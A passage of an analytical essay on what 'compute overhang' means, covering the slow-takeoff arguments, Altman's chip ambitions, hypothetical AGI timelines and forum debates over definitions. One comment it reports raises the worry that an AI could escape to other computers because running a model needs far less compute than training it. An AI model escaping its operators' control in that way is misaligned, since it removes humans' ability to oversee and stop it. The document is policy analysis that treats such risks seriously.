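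Another commenter under Hadshar and Lintz's post argued that a company can choose only whether to accelerate, not whether takeoff is slow, and must choose without knowing how takeoff will go. He imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 1 per cent if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and the chance is 5 per cent if companies hold back and 50 per cent if they accelerate. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 3 per cent if companies hold back and 25 per cent if they accelerate.

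With those numbers, accelerating would be right even if the second world had only a 3 per cent probability. But that result depends almost entirely on the assumed jump from 5 to 50 per cent. If accelerating raised the chance only from 5 to 6 per cent, it would be right only if the second world were more likely than the first. The evidence on overhangs doesn't support an effect anywhere near 45 percentage points.

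### Using up an overhang on purpose

Christiano made his estimate in reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post criticizes the idea that safety researchers should draw out the abilities of existing models so that nobody is surprised later. People call these unused abilities a "capability overhang". Unlike a compute overhang, it consists of skills a model already has or could easily acquire, but the case for using it up early is much the same.

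The post's example is Christiano's defence of his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He had argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt when they realized their mistake.

Conjecture's writers replied that using up a capability overhang is the same as making AI more capable. They also argued that progress compounds, so a small advance today could bring a catastrophe much closer. Since faster progress already brings money and prestige, they thought arguments for it should have to be overwhelming, not just plausible.

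Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that the point about compounding was mistaken. If capabilities double every year and somebody makes a year's progress overnight, AI will be twice as capable at every later date as it would have been. But it will reach any given level, including a dangerous one, exactly one year sooner, however far away that level is. The supposedly small advance in the post's graph equalled between a third and a half of the progress left before the catastrophe. The writers said the graph was meant only to show that early effects grow. Shah was right about the dates, and Christiano's estimate is lower, at half a year, because it allows for the inputs that don't speed up.

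A commenter who worked at OpenAI then gave two conditions for using up an overhang to be clearly good. Someone must be almost certain to use it up eventually, and using it up early must not affect progress in other ways, such as by attracting investment or giving people new ideas.

He illustrated this with two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only thing between the world and AGI, so using it up makes AGI arrive. In the second, AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and somebody makes five years of progress happen instantly. Progress then stops for five years before resuming as before, so AGI arrives on the same date, but researchers have five extra years to study much better models. He thought the real world was usually closer to the first case. After Shah objected that it makes no sense to reject an action for having any bad effect at all, the commenter softened his claim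 to say that using up an overhang usually loses more time than it gains, though he admitted this was partly intuition.

ChatGPT is a useful test of the second condition. Christiano thought it had a large impact because people greatly underestimated what language models could already do, and he expected something else to correct them soon if ChatGPT hadn't. But its success also brought money into AI and helped to start a race between Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT shortened timelines by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Both estimates imply that the release sped up AI development as well as making the surprise come earlier.

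The same side effect weakens the case for using up a compute overhang. Suppose a lab does a training run twice as large as the previous record. U doubles, and the room to scale up falls by half. If investors are impressed by the new model and double the lab's budget for chips, A doubles too. The lab then has as much room to scale up as before, and everyone is closer to AGI.

### Altman's plans for more chips

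A year after Altman gave a smaller overhang as a reason to hurry, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion from the United Arab Emirates and other investors to make more AI chips. According to GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's chip ambitions*, he wanted the venture to become another major player in an industry prone to bottlenecks.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (Obsolete, 2024) that this plan contradicted the essay. Lovely reconstructs Altman's reasoning as follows. If the first AGI takes nearly all the compute anyone can afford, and improving it takes even more, the supply of chips will limit the speed of takeoff. More chips would then bring AGI sooner and make takeoff faster, without anyone necessarily understanding AI better. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise the whole sum, but even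 1 per cent of it would have nearly doubled a year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

A critic quoted in a forum copy of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argued that nobody could try to multiply investment in hardware and still expect people to believe that OpenAI had to push ahead because of overhang. He also thought it would be insane for the United States to let the factories go to the Emirates, which would have weakened the coordination Altman said he wanted.

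Altman's essay also suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit growth in the compute used to create new models. If they did so while new factories multiplied the supply of chips, a pause overhang would build up, which is in tension with the essay's own argument.

Some LessWrong readers defended the plan. One argued that a compute overhang is dangerous because it is released all at once. He imagined a world in which investors ignored AI for another 20 years while chips became 256 times cheaper. A $7 trillion investment would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody would eventually train a very powerful AI on hardware that was already everywhere. In the real world, he wrote, companies use new AI chips immediately, so developers see problems as they scale up and have time to fix them. He also thought chips designed for today's models might not be able to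 run a very different, more dangerous kind of model.

Steven Byrnes replied that, because the question was how Altman's chip project would change takeoff, the right comparison was a world with the same OpenAI but no chip project, not a world that had ignored AI for two decades. He also doubted that specialized chips would be safer. Factories can switch to other designs when those are more profitable, and even if they don't, a glut of one kind of chip leads other factories to make more of the other kinds. When Byrnes pressed the point, the defender agreed that the project would make takeoff faster but still did not think it would make it sudden.

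Another reader believed that advancing every technology would reduce every kind of overhang. Byrnes answered with two thought experiments. If the next century's progress all happened tonight, powerful AGI would exist tomorrow, so faster progress doesn't always slow takeoff. If everyone hibernated for 20 years and then carried on where they had left off, takeoff would be exactly as fast as it would have been without the pause, so delay doesn't always speed it up.

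Anyone who wants to hurry for the sake of a slow takeoff must therefore have a particular bottleneck in mind, ideally one that will take a long time to clear. They can speed up everything else, and AGI will still have to wait for that bottleneck. Byrnes thought that most people who expected current methods to lead to AGI, apparently including Altman in 2023, saw the supply of chips as a large part of it. For them, chip supply should be the last thing to speed up. The other reader conceded that he had perhaps got carried away.

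Byrnes has the stronger argument here, and the plan doesn't obviously work with a different bottleneck either. If AGI is held up by a missing insight, new chips add to the waiting overhang. If it is held up by a lack of better training data, for example, the chips will be available to run copies when the data arrives. Using the chips immediately helps only with the scale-up overhang, and only to the extent that developers use them for larger training runs.

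Altman's plans don't make his 2023 argument false, since an argument can be sound even if the person who made it ignores it. They do suggest that concern about overhang was not guiding OpenAI's decisions. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the argument an excuse that the rush for hardware revealed to be hollow. Altman may instead have changed his mind, and Lovely invited him to explain if he had.

OpenAI has since pursued hardware on nearly the scale that people found incredible in 2024. KiK, in *Sam Altman Stopped Overseeing AI Safety. He Is Building Datacenters Instead*, puts OpenAI's data-centre commitments at $1.4 trillion over eight years, a fifth of the reported $7 trillion. According to the post, Altman gave up overseeing safety to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and construction, and handed that role to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Buying chips is different from building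 factories, but orders of that size give manufacturers a strong reason to expand.

Altman's view of takeoff has changed too. In January 2025 he told the psychologist Adam Grant that a fast takeoff, over a small number of years rather than a decade, seemed more possible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment, but as a series of steady improvements. These views are compatible, but they weaken his old reason for hurrying. If progress will be continuous anyway, developers don't need to build AGI early to make it continuous, and if takeoff is likely to be fast, adding chips seems harder to justify.

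In June 2025 Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started. This has some support if takeoff begins before AGI, as in Davidson's definition. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents now handled much of the troubleshooting. People still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. If this is already the period that Hadshar and Lintz wanted to lengthen, a lab that hurries now gives up that valuable time.

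## How the meanings produce apparent disagreement

Two people can agree on every number about chips and algorithms and still disagree about whether an early AGI would leave a large overhang. They may be using different definitions, or assuming different reasons why AGI would arrive early.

Suppose the most compute one project could put into a training run within a year (A) is 10²⁷ operations, and the largest run so far (U) used 10²⁶. Here are four hypothetical ways AGI could arrive from that starting point.

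### Four histories from one starting point

In the early run, current algorithms are good enough, and AGI needs only 2×10²⁶ operations (R). A lab reaches AGI this year by doubling the record for training compute. It could then train a successor with five times the compute.

In the steady race, AGI initially requires 10³⁰ operations, a thousand times what any project can gather. The compute a project can gather (A) triples every year, and better algorithms cut the requirement (R) to a third every year, so A/R grows ninefold a year. A reaches R after about 3.1 years, at 3.2×10²⁸ operations. The run that produces AGI uses all the compute the project has, so the project can't do a larger run at that point.

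In the late-insight case, no amount of compute is enough until somebody has a particular idea. The idea comes in year 10 and sets R at 10²⁷. By then A, which has tripled every year, has reached 5.9×10³¹, which is 59,000 times what AGI needs, or about 4.8 orders of magnitude more. If the idea had come on the first day, A would have equalled R, with no surplus.

In the capped history, governments limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations for eight years. Meanwhile A, the largest run developers could do without the cap, grows 1.4-fold a year, and R, the compute needed for AGI, halves every year from 10³⁰. When the cap ends, A is 1.5×10²⁸ and R is 3.9×10²⁷. Developers can suddenly do a run about 150 times larger than the cap allowed (2.2 orders of magnitude). Most of that increase, a factor of 39, is needed to reach R, which leaves a factor of only 3.8 beyond it. With the same growth rates and no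 cap, AGI would have arrived after 6.7 years, when A had only just reached R.

| History | AGI arrives after | What arrived last | A/R on that day | Copies the project could run | Gap to human learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early run | Less than a year | The decision to do a larger run | 5 | 4.5 million | 200-fold |
| Steady race | 3.1 years | Enough compute | 1 | 11 million | 32,000-fold |
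| Capped | 8 years | Permission | 3.8 | 15 million | 3,900-fold |
| Late insight | 10 years | The idea | 59,000 | 120 billion | 1,000-fold |

The copies column uses the earlier rule of thumb for language models and assumes that the project runs copies on all its chips. The last column divides R by 10²⁴ operations, Davidson and Houlden's estimate for human learning. The figure of 120 billion copies is not a reliable estimate, because a new method might not follow the rule for language models and nobody expects a project's compute to triple every year for ten years.

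The overhang depends on which ingredient of AGI comes last, not on the date AGI arrives. If compute comes last, developers use it as soon as they have enough, but compute can accumulate while they wait for an idea, a decision or permission. If the late insight came after 3.1 years instead of ten, A would be the same as in the steady race on that day, but A/R would be 32, compared with 1 in the steady race. And if AGI in the steady race needed 10³³ operations at the start instead of 10³⁰, it would take twice as long to arrive and there would still be no surplus.

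The steady race also assumes that the leading project is willing to use all the compute it has. U would have to grow about sixfold a year to catch up with A by the time AGI arrives, somewhat faster than the largest runs have grown on average since 2020. If labs never put more than a tenth of A into a single run, which is closer to how they were behaving in late 2026, AGI would arrive about a year later, after 4.2 years, and the leading project would have a tenfold surplus.

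Two people who disagree about whether sooner is safer can both be right about the scenarios they compare. One compares the early run with the steady race and concludes that an earlier AGI leaves more room to scale up, a factor of 5 rather than 1. The other compares the steady race with the late insight and concludes that an earlier AGI leaves far less room, a factor of 1 rather than 59,000.

They could disagree even about the same pair. The early run leaves more room for a larger training run than the steady race does, but it allows fewer copies and leaves a smaller gap to human learning. A person who worries about copies would say the earlier AGI has the smaller overhang, while a person who worries about bigger training runs would say it has the larger one.

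### The five meanings side by side

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a page that collects posts on the subject, shows how easy it is to confuse the meanings. It lists Jones's worry about scaling up GPT-3 and Hippke's chess measurements, and it cites Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter about running AI on surplus hardware. Someone who read all three could come away with three different ideas of what an overhang is.

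| Overhang | Comparison | Does a sooner AGI shrink it? | Evidence that would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | A with U | Usually not, while runs are still growing towards A | The size of labs' fleets and of their largest runs |
| Waiting | A with R on the day of the insight | Yes | No direct evidence beforehand; past algorithmic jumps give a rough guide |
| Copies | The chips available with the chips one copy needs | Yes, but it stays large | Agents per chip, and tokens per finished task |
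| Post-AGI | The first AGI with what better software could get from the same compute | Unclear | The pace of software progress when AI does the research and the stock of chips is fixed |
| Pause | A with the limit on training runs | Depends on what causes the delay | Chip purchases under a limit, and how fast developers catch up afterwards |

Good evidence about one kind of overhang can be nearly useless for another. For example, the number of chips OpenAI owns is central to the scale-up overhang, but it doesn't help predict how large the next algorithmic insight will be.

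The post-AGI overhang is the hardest to measure with current data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks how much the company's researchers use AI agents, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. These are sensible measures of whether AI is speeding up research, but OpenAI's stock of chips was also growing, and the post-AGI overhang concerns progress on a fixed stock. A better test would be to give a team of AI agents a fixed set of chips for a year and see whether each efficiency gain came faster than the one before.

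An exchange in the comments at AI Impacts shows why the copies row needs its own evidence. A reader thought that much of what people mean by "overhang" is that running a model takes far less compute than training it. The reader wrote that GPT-4 had probably needed about 10,000 chips for training but could run on about 8. Tripling a model's size takes about nine times as much compute for training but only three times as much for running, so the mismatch grows with each generation. The reader worried that an AI might escape to other computers. A limit on training runs that did not restrict other computing power would then make the mismatch larger.

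The reply at AI Impacts agreed that the mismatch existed, but said that small changes in it probably shouldn't affect anyone's decisions and that this use of "overhang" had become less common. It said the absolute cost of inference mattered more, which seems right. If training and running the model both became ten times cheaper, the ratio of 10,000 to 8 wouldn't change, but anyone who had the model could run ten times as many copies for the same money.

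### The 2023 thread, reply by reply

People in the LessWrong thread about Altman's footnote were confused in the same way, even though they were trying hard to understand each other. The thread began with the puzzle described earlier, that if AGI comes soon, developers won't have reached the limits of compute, so there should be more overhang, not less.

The first reply's explanation was that if people delayed work on AGI for ten years, hardware would improve so much that an AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop. This implied that present machines either can't run a superintelligence or would need huge and noticeable amounts of compute to do it.

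This explanation changes the subject twice, from training a system to running a finished one, and from AGI arriving soon to people putting off work on it. Another claim in the reply is that a delay would also produce better algorithms, which would make it even easier for small projects to build something dangerous. But under a universal halt to AGI work, better algorithms could come only from other fields or from people who ignored the halt. The claim fits a situation where only the leading labs hold back.

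The puzzled commenter agreed that the argument made sense on that reading but found the terminology confusing. They then distinguished two scenarios that people could describe as ten-year timelines. In one, people keep working and AGI takes ten years. In the other, they stop research for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately.

The commenter noted that the two scenarios imply very different starting points, as measured by "2020 training compute requirements". This term comes from a forecasting framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and means the compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. The requirement must be higher if people keep working, because ten years of better algorithms will have reduced the compute needed before anyone succeeds.

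In the steady race, A triples and R falls threefold every year. If AGI still takes ten years at those rates, R must have started at about 3.5×10³⁶ operations, which means AGI is extremely hard. If algorithmic research instead stops for ten years and only hardware improves, R can't have started above 5.9×10³¹ operations, or the project still couldn't afford AGI when work resumed.

The overhangs differ too. If algorithmic research continues, A reaches R in year 10, with no surplus. Suppose instead that R starts at 10³⁰ and people stop all algorithmic research for ten years while factories keep making chips. When they return, R is still 10³⁰ and A is 59 times what it was. Without the halt, they would have reached AGI after 3.1 years with no surplus. So the halt makes the overhang larger in this world, but a ten-year timeline doesn't generally imply a large overhang.

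Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the first reply was about the effect of stopping, while the original question was about what the world looks like if AGI is close.

Later in the thread, after hearing that not everyone used the term the same way, the commenter defined an overhang as existing to the degree that somebody might invent an algorithm that leads to transformative AI before developers have scaled up as far as they currently could. This makes the overhang a matter of probability. It exists if today's methods are already enough for transformative AI, or if researchers have a realistic chance of finding an insight that would be enough.

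On this definition, the late-insight world has an overhang for years before anyone can detect it. In year 5, A is 243 times what AGI would need if the missing idea were known. A survey of every data centre would not reveal this, because the surplus depends on an algorithm nobody has written yet. Two well-informed people could look at the same chips and disagree about the overhang because they disagree about the odds of a discovery.

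The commenter also raised the post-AGI reading of Altman's remark, which they thought arguably fitted Bostrom's discussion better. In their last comment, they wrote that the best defence of Altman's view was probably Christiano's argument that time later is worth more than time now. That argument depends only on whether faster progress now makes later progress slower, not on which overhang Altman had in mind.

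### What stays in dispute

Some disagreements disappear once people say which gap they mean. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists as a possible crux whether compute overhang will increase or decrease over time. Both can happen at once. As long as developers enlarge their training runs faster than their fleets grow, the scale-up overhang shrinks, while the number of copies that the world's chips could run keeps growing. Similarly, Hadshar and Lintz could be right that overhang was low in 2023 compared with later, even if the puzzled commenter is right that it was already large.

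Agreeing on a definition would not settle another of their cruxes, which is whether anyone can slow AI development without increasing the overhang. The answer depends on which restrictions governments can enforce. The first person to reply in the 2023 thread made a similar point, doubting that anyone had a good idea of how well people could govern the rate of progress.

The disagreement about the size of R is also real. Gloor argued that people who oppose compute limits because of overhang have two options. They can believe that transformative AI is too far off to arrive during ramp-up, which he thought required more confidence in long timelines than anyone should have. Or they can accept that things will probably go badly if it arrives during ramp-up, and argue that faster progress now helps enough in other scenarios to make up for that.

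Gloor was sceptical of the second option because slowing down too late can't be undone, while slowing down too early may do little harm. If transformative AI is more than a decade away, developers who get around the limits can't yet build anything catastrophic. This is a strong argument against waiting for certainty, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about a pause overhang, because a limit that starts early and ends suddenly can leave more compute for the eventual jump. Gloor's version partly avoids this problem, since he wanted experts to be able to authorise larger runs and was open to limits that rise over time.

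He also expected a "phase transition" in which AI abilities change abruptly. People who expect gradual progress hope to use each generation of capable but harmless AI to prepare society for the next. Gloor thought AI would first speed up tasks that are easy to automate, and he did not expect these to include solving alignment or helping governments coordinate. No definition of overhang settles whether this kind of preparation would work.

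In a similar case, everyone discussing *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* accepted that the subject was copies but disagreed about whether a million copies could learn from each other. One commenter pointed out that training a model on a new task often makes it slightly worse at others, so nobody could merge a million separately trained copies into one model with all their skills. A second commenter answered that large training clusters already combine updates from thousands of machines that are slightly out of step. Copies at work could send their hardest examples to a central model, which would learn from them and send updates back.

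devrandom, who wrote the post, didn't think a million separate updates would be necessary. Most copies would have little worth remembering, and a single update, perhaps once an hour, could go to all of them. The first commenter maintained that specialised models would do better than identical ones, in which case an update for the copies that write software might be useless to the copies that study genomes. The second replied that models of each kind could still share updates among themselves. This is a dispute about how neural networks learn, and researchers can test it.

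### Three remedies

*Taboo “compute overhang”* proposes that people avoid the term or define it whenever they use it. Alternatively, they could adopt a standard meaning, and the author's best candidate is the room to scale up the largest training runs quickly. The author recommends the same care with "takeoff speed", "transformative AI" and "warning shot" when people mean something precise by them, but doesn't mind vague uses.

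Writers can easily avoid the term. "A lab could do a run ten times larger within a year" is about as short as "there is one order of magnitude of compute overhang", and few people would misread it. If Altman had written that shorter timelines would leave fewer spare chips, readers would immediately have asked what the chips were for.

Defining the term also helps avoid apparent disagreement. devrandom's post used AI Impacts' definition, and much of the criticism was about memory, cost and whether copies are useful, which helped correct the estimate. In the thread about Altman's footnote, nobody had a definition to work from, and commenters spent most of their effort trying to work out what he had meant.

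A single standard meaning of "compute overhang" would save people from repeating definitions, and room to scale up is a reasonable choice because outsiders can estimate it. But a commenter objected that the proposal "has little to do with hard vs. soft takeoff", the context in which Bostrom had used the phrase.

This objection is serious because, on the day AGI arrives in the steady race, the largest training run has used all the project's compute, so the proposed standard implies no overhang. Yet the project could run 11 million copies of its AGI, which would learn 32,000 times less efficiently than humans. Someone told there was no overhang might expect a slow takeoff and so overlook most of what worried Bostrom.

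The commenter proposed distinguishing pre-AGI overhangs from post-AGI ones, and the post's author agreed that these seemed useful concepts in some contexts. The distinction restores Bostrom's subject but doesn't solve the original puzzle, because pre-AGI overhang covers both current algorithms and a missing insight. An earlier AGI usually leaves more room in the first case and a smaller surplus in the second, so people who agreed to discuss only pre-AGI overhang could still have the same argument.

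Another comment defended a meaning that the proposed standard would exclude. Its writer thought it important to be able to discuss the chance that researchers are one or a few easy insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest runs to date. This meaning compares R with U rather than with A. On Byrnes's guess for a brain-like method, U is already about 47,000 times what AGI would need, and A is about 900,000 times. The writer conceded that the concept is fuzzy, because even somebody who knew every possible AGI design couldn't say how long researchers would take to find one. But forecasts of discoveries are always uncertain in that way, and people still need to make them.

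The commenter who listed seven uses of the term included several that are consequences of an overhang rather than gaps. One was how likely controls on compute are to change the course of AI research. Another was whether small, obscure labs could make great progress without outsiders noticing. These would be clearer as separate claims, since a large scale-up overhang mostly helps companies with enormous numbers of chips and does nothing for a small lab. Another participant responded to the confusion by coining the term "Singularity Criticality" for the way AI tools speed up progress before AGI exists.

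People have had a similar argument about "fast" and "slow" takeoff. In *Thomas Larsen’s Shortform*, Larsen calls these concepts unclear and would prefer that people say how much time they expect between particular milestones, such as automating coding and automating all AI research. He also thinks people attach other assumptions to the terms, such as that the public will have recognized the danger if takeoff is slow.

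One respondent agreed that the names were bad but said the difference between smooth and sharp progress had been a main source of disagreement about AI safety for about ten years. If people gave only dates, they might stop discussing why they expected a jump. The same could happen with overhang if people replaced the word with numbers for A, U and R. Two forecasters could both predict a tenfold surplus when AGI arrives, one because she expects labs to be cautious about large runs and the other because he expects a new algorithm. They would probably want different policies, so they need to give the reason along with the number.

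People also use "overhang" for gaps that have little to do with spare compute, such as the "capability overhang" in the 2023 debate about Conjecture's post. Mollick's *The Overhang* (2026) uses that phrase for the gap between what AI models can do and what almost anyone does with them. For example, he hadn't known that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so to make a trailer for his book. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) applies the phrase to a gap between people, reporting that the typical power user relies on about seven times as much of the models' advanced "thinking capabilities" as the typical user. If more people learned to use the models fully, these capability gaps would shrink, and AI companies would need more chips to meet the demand.
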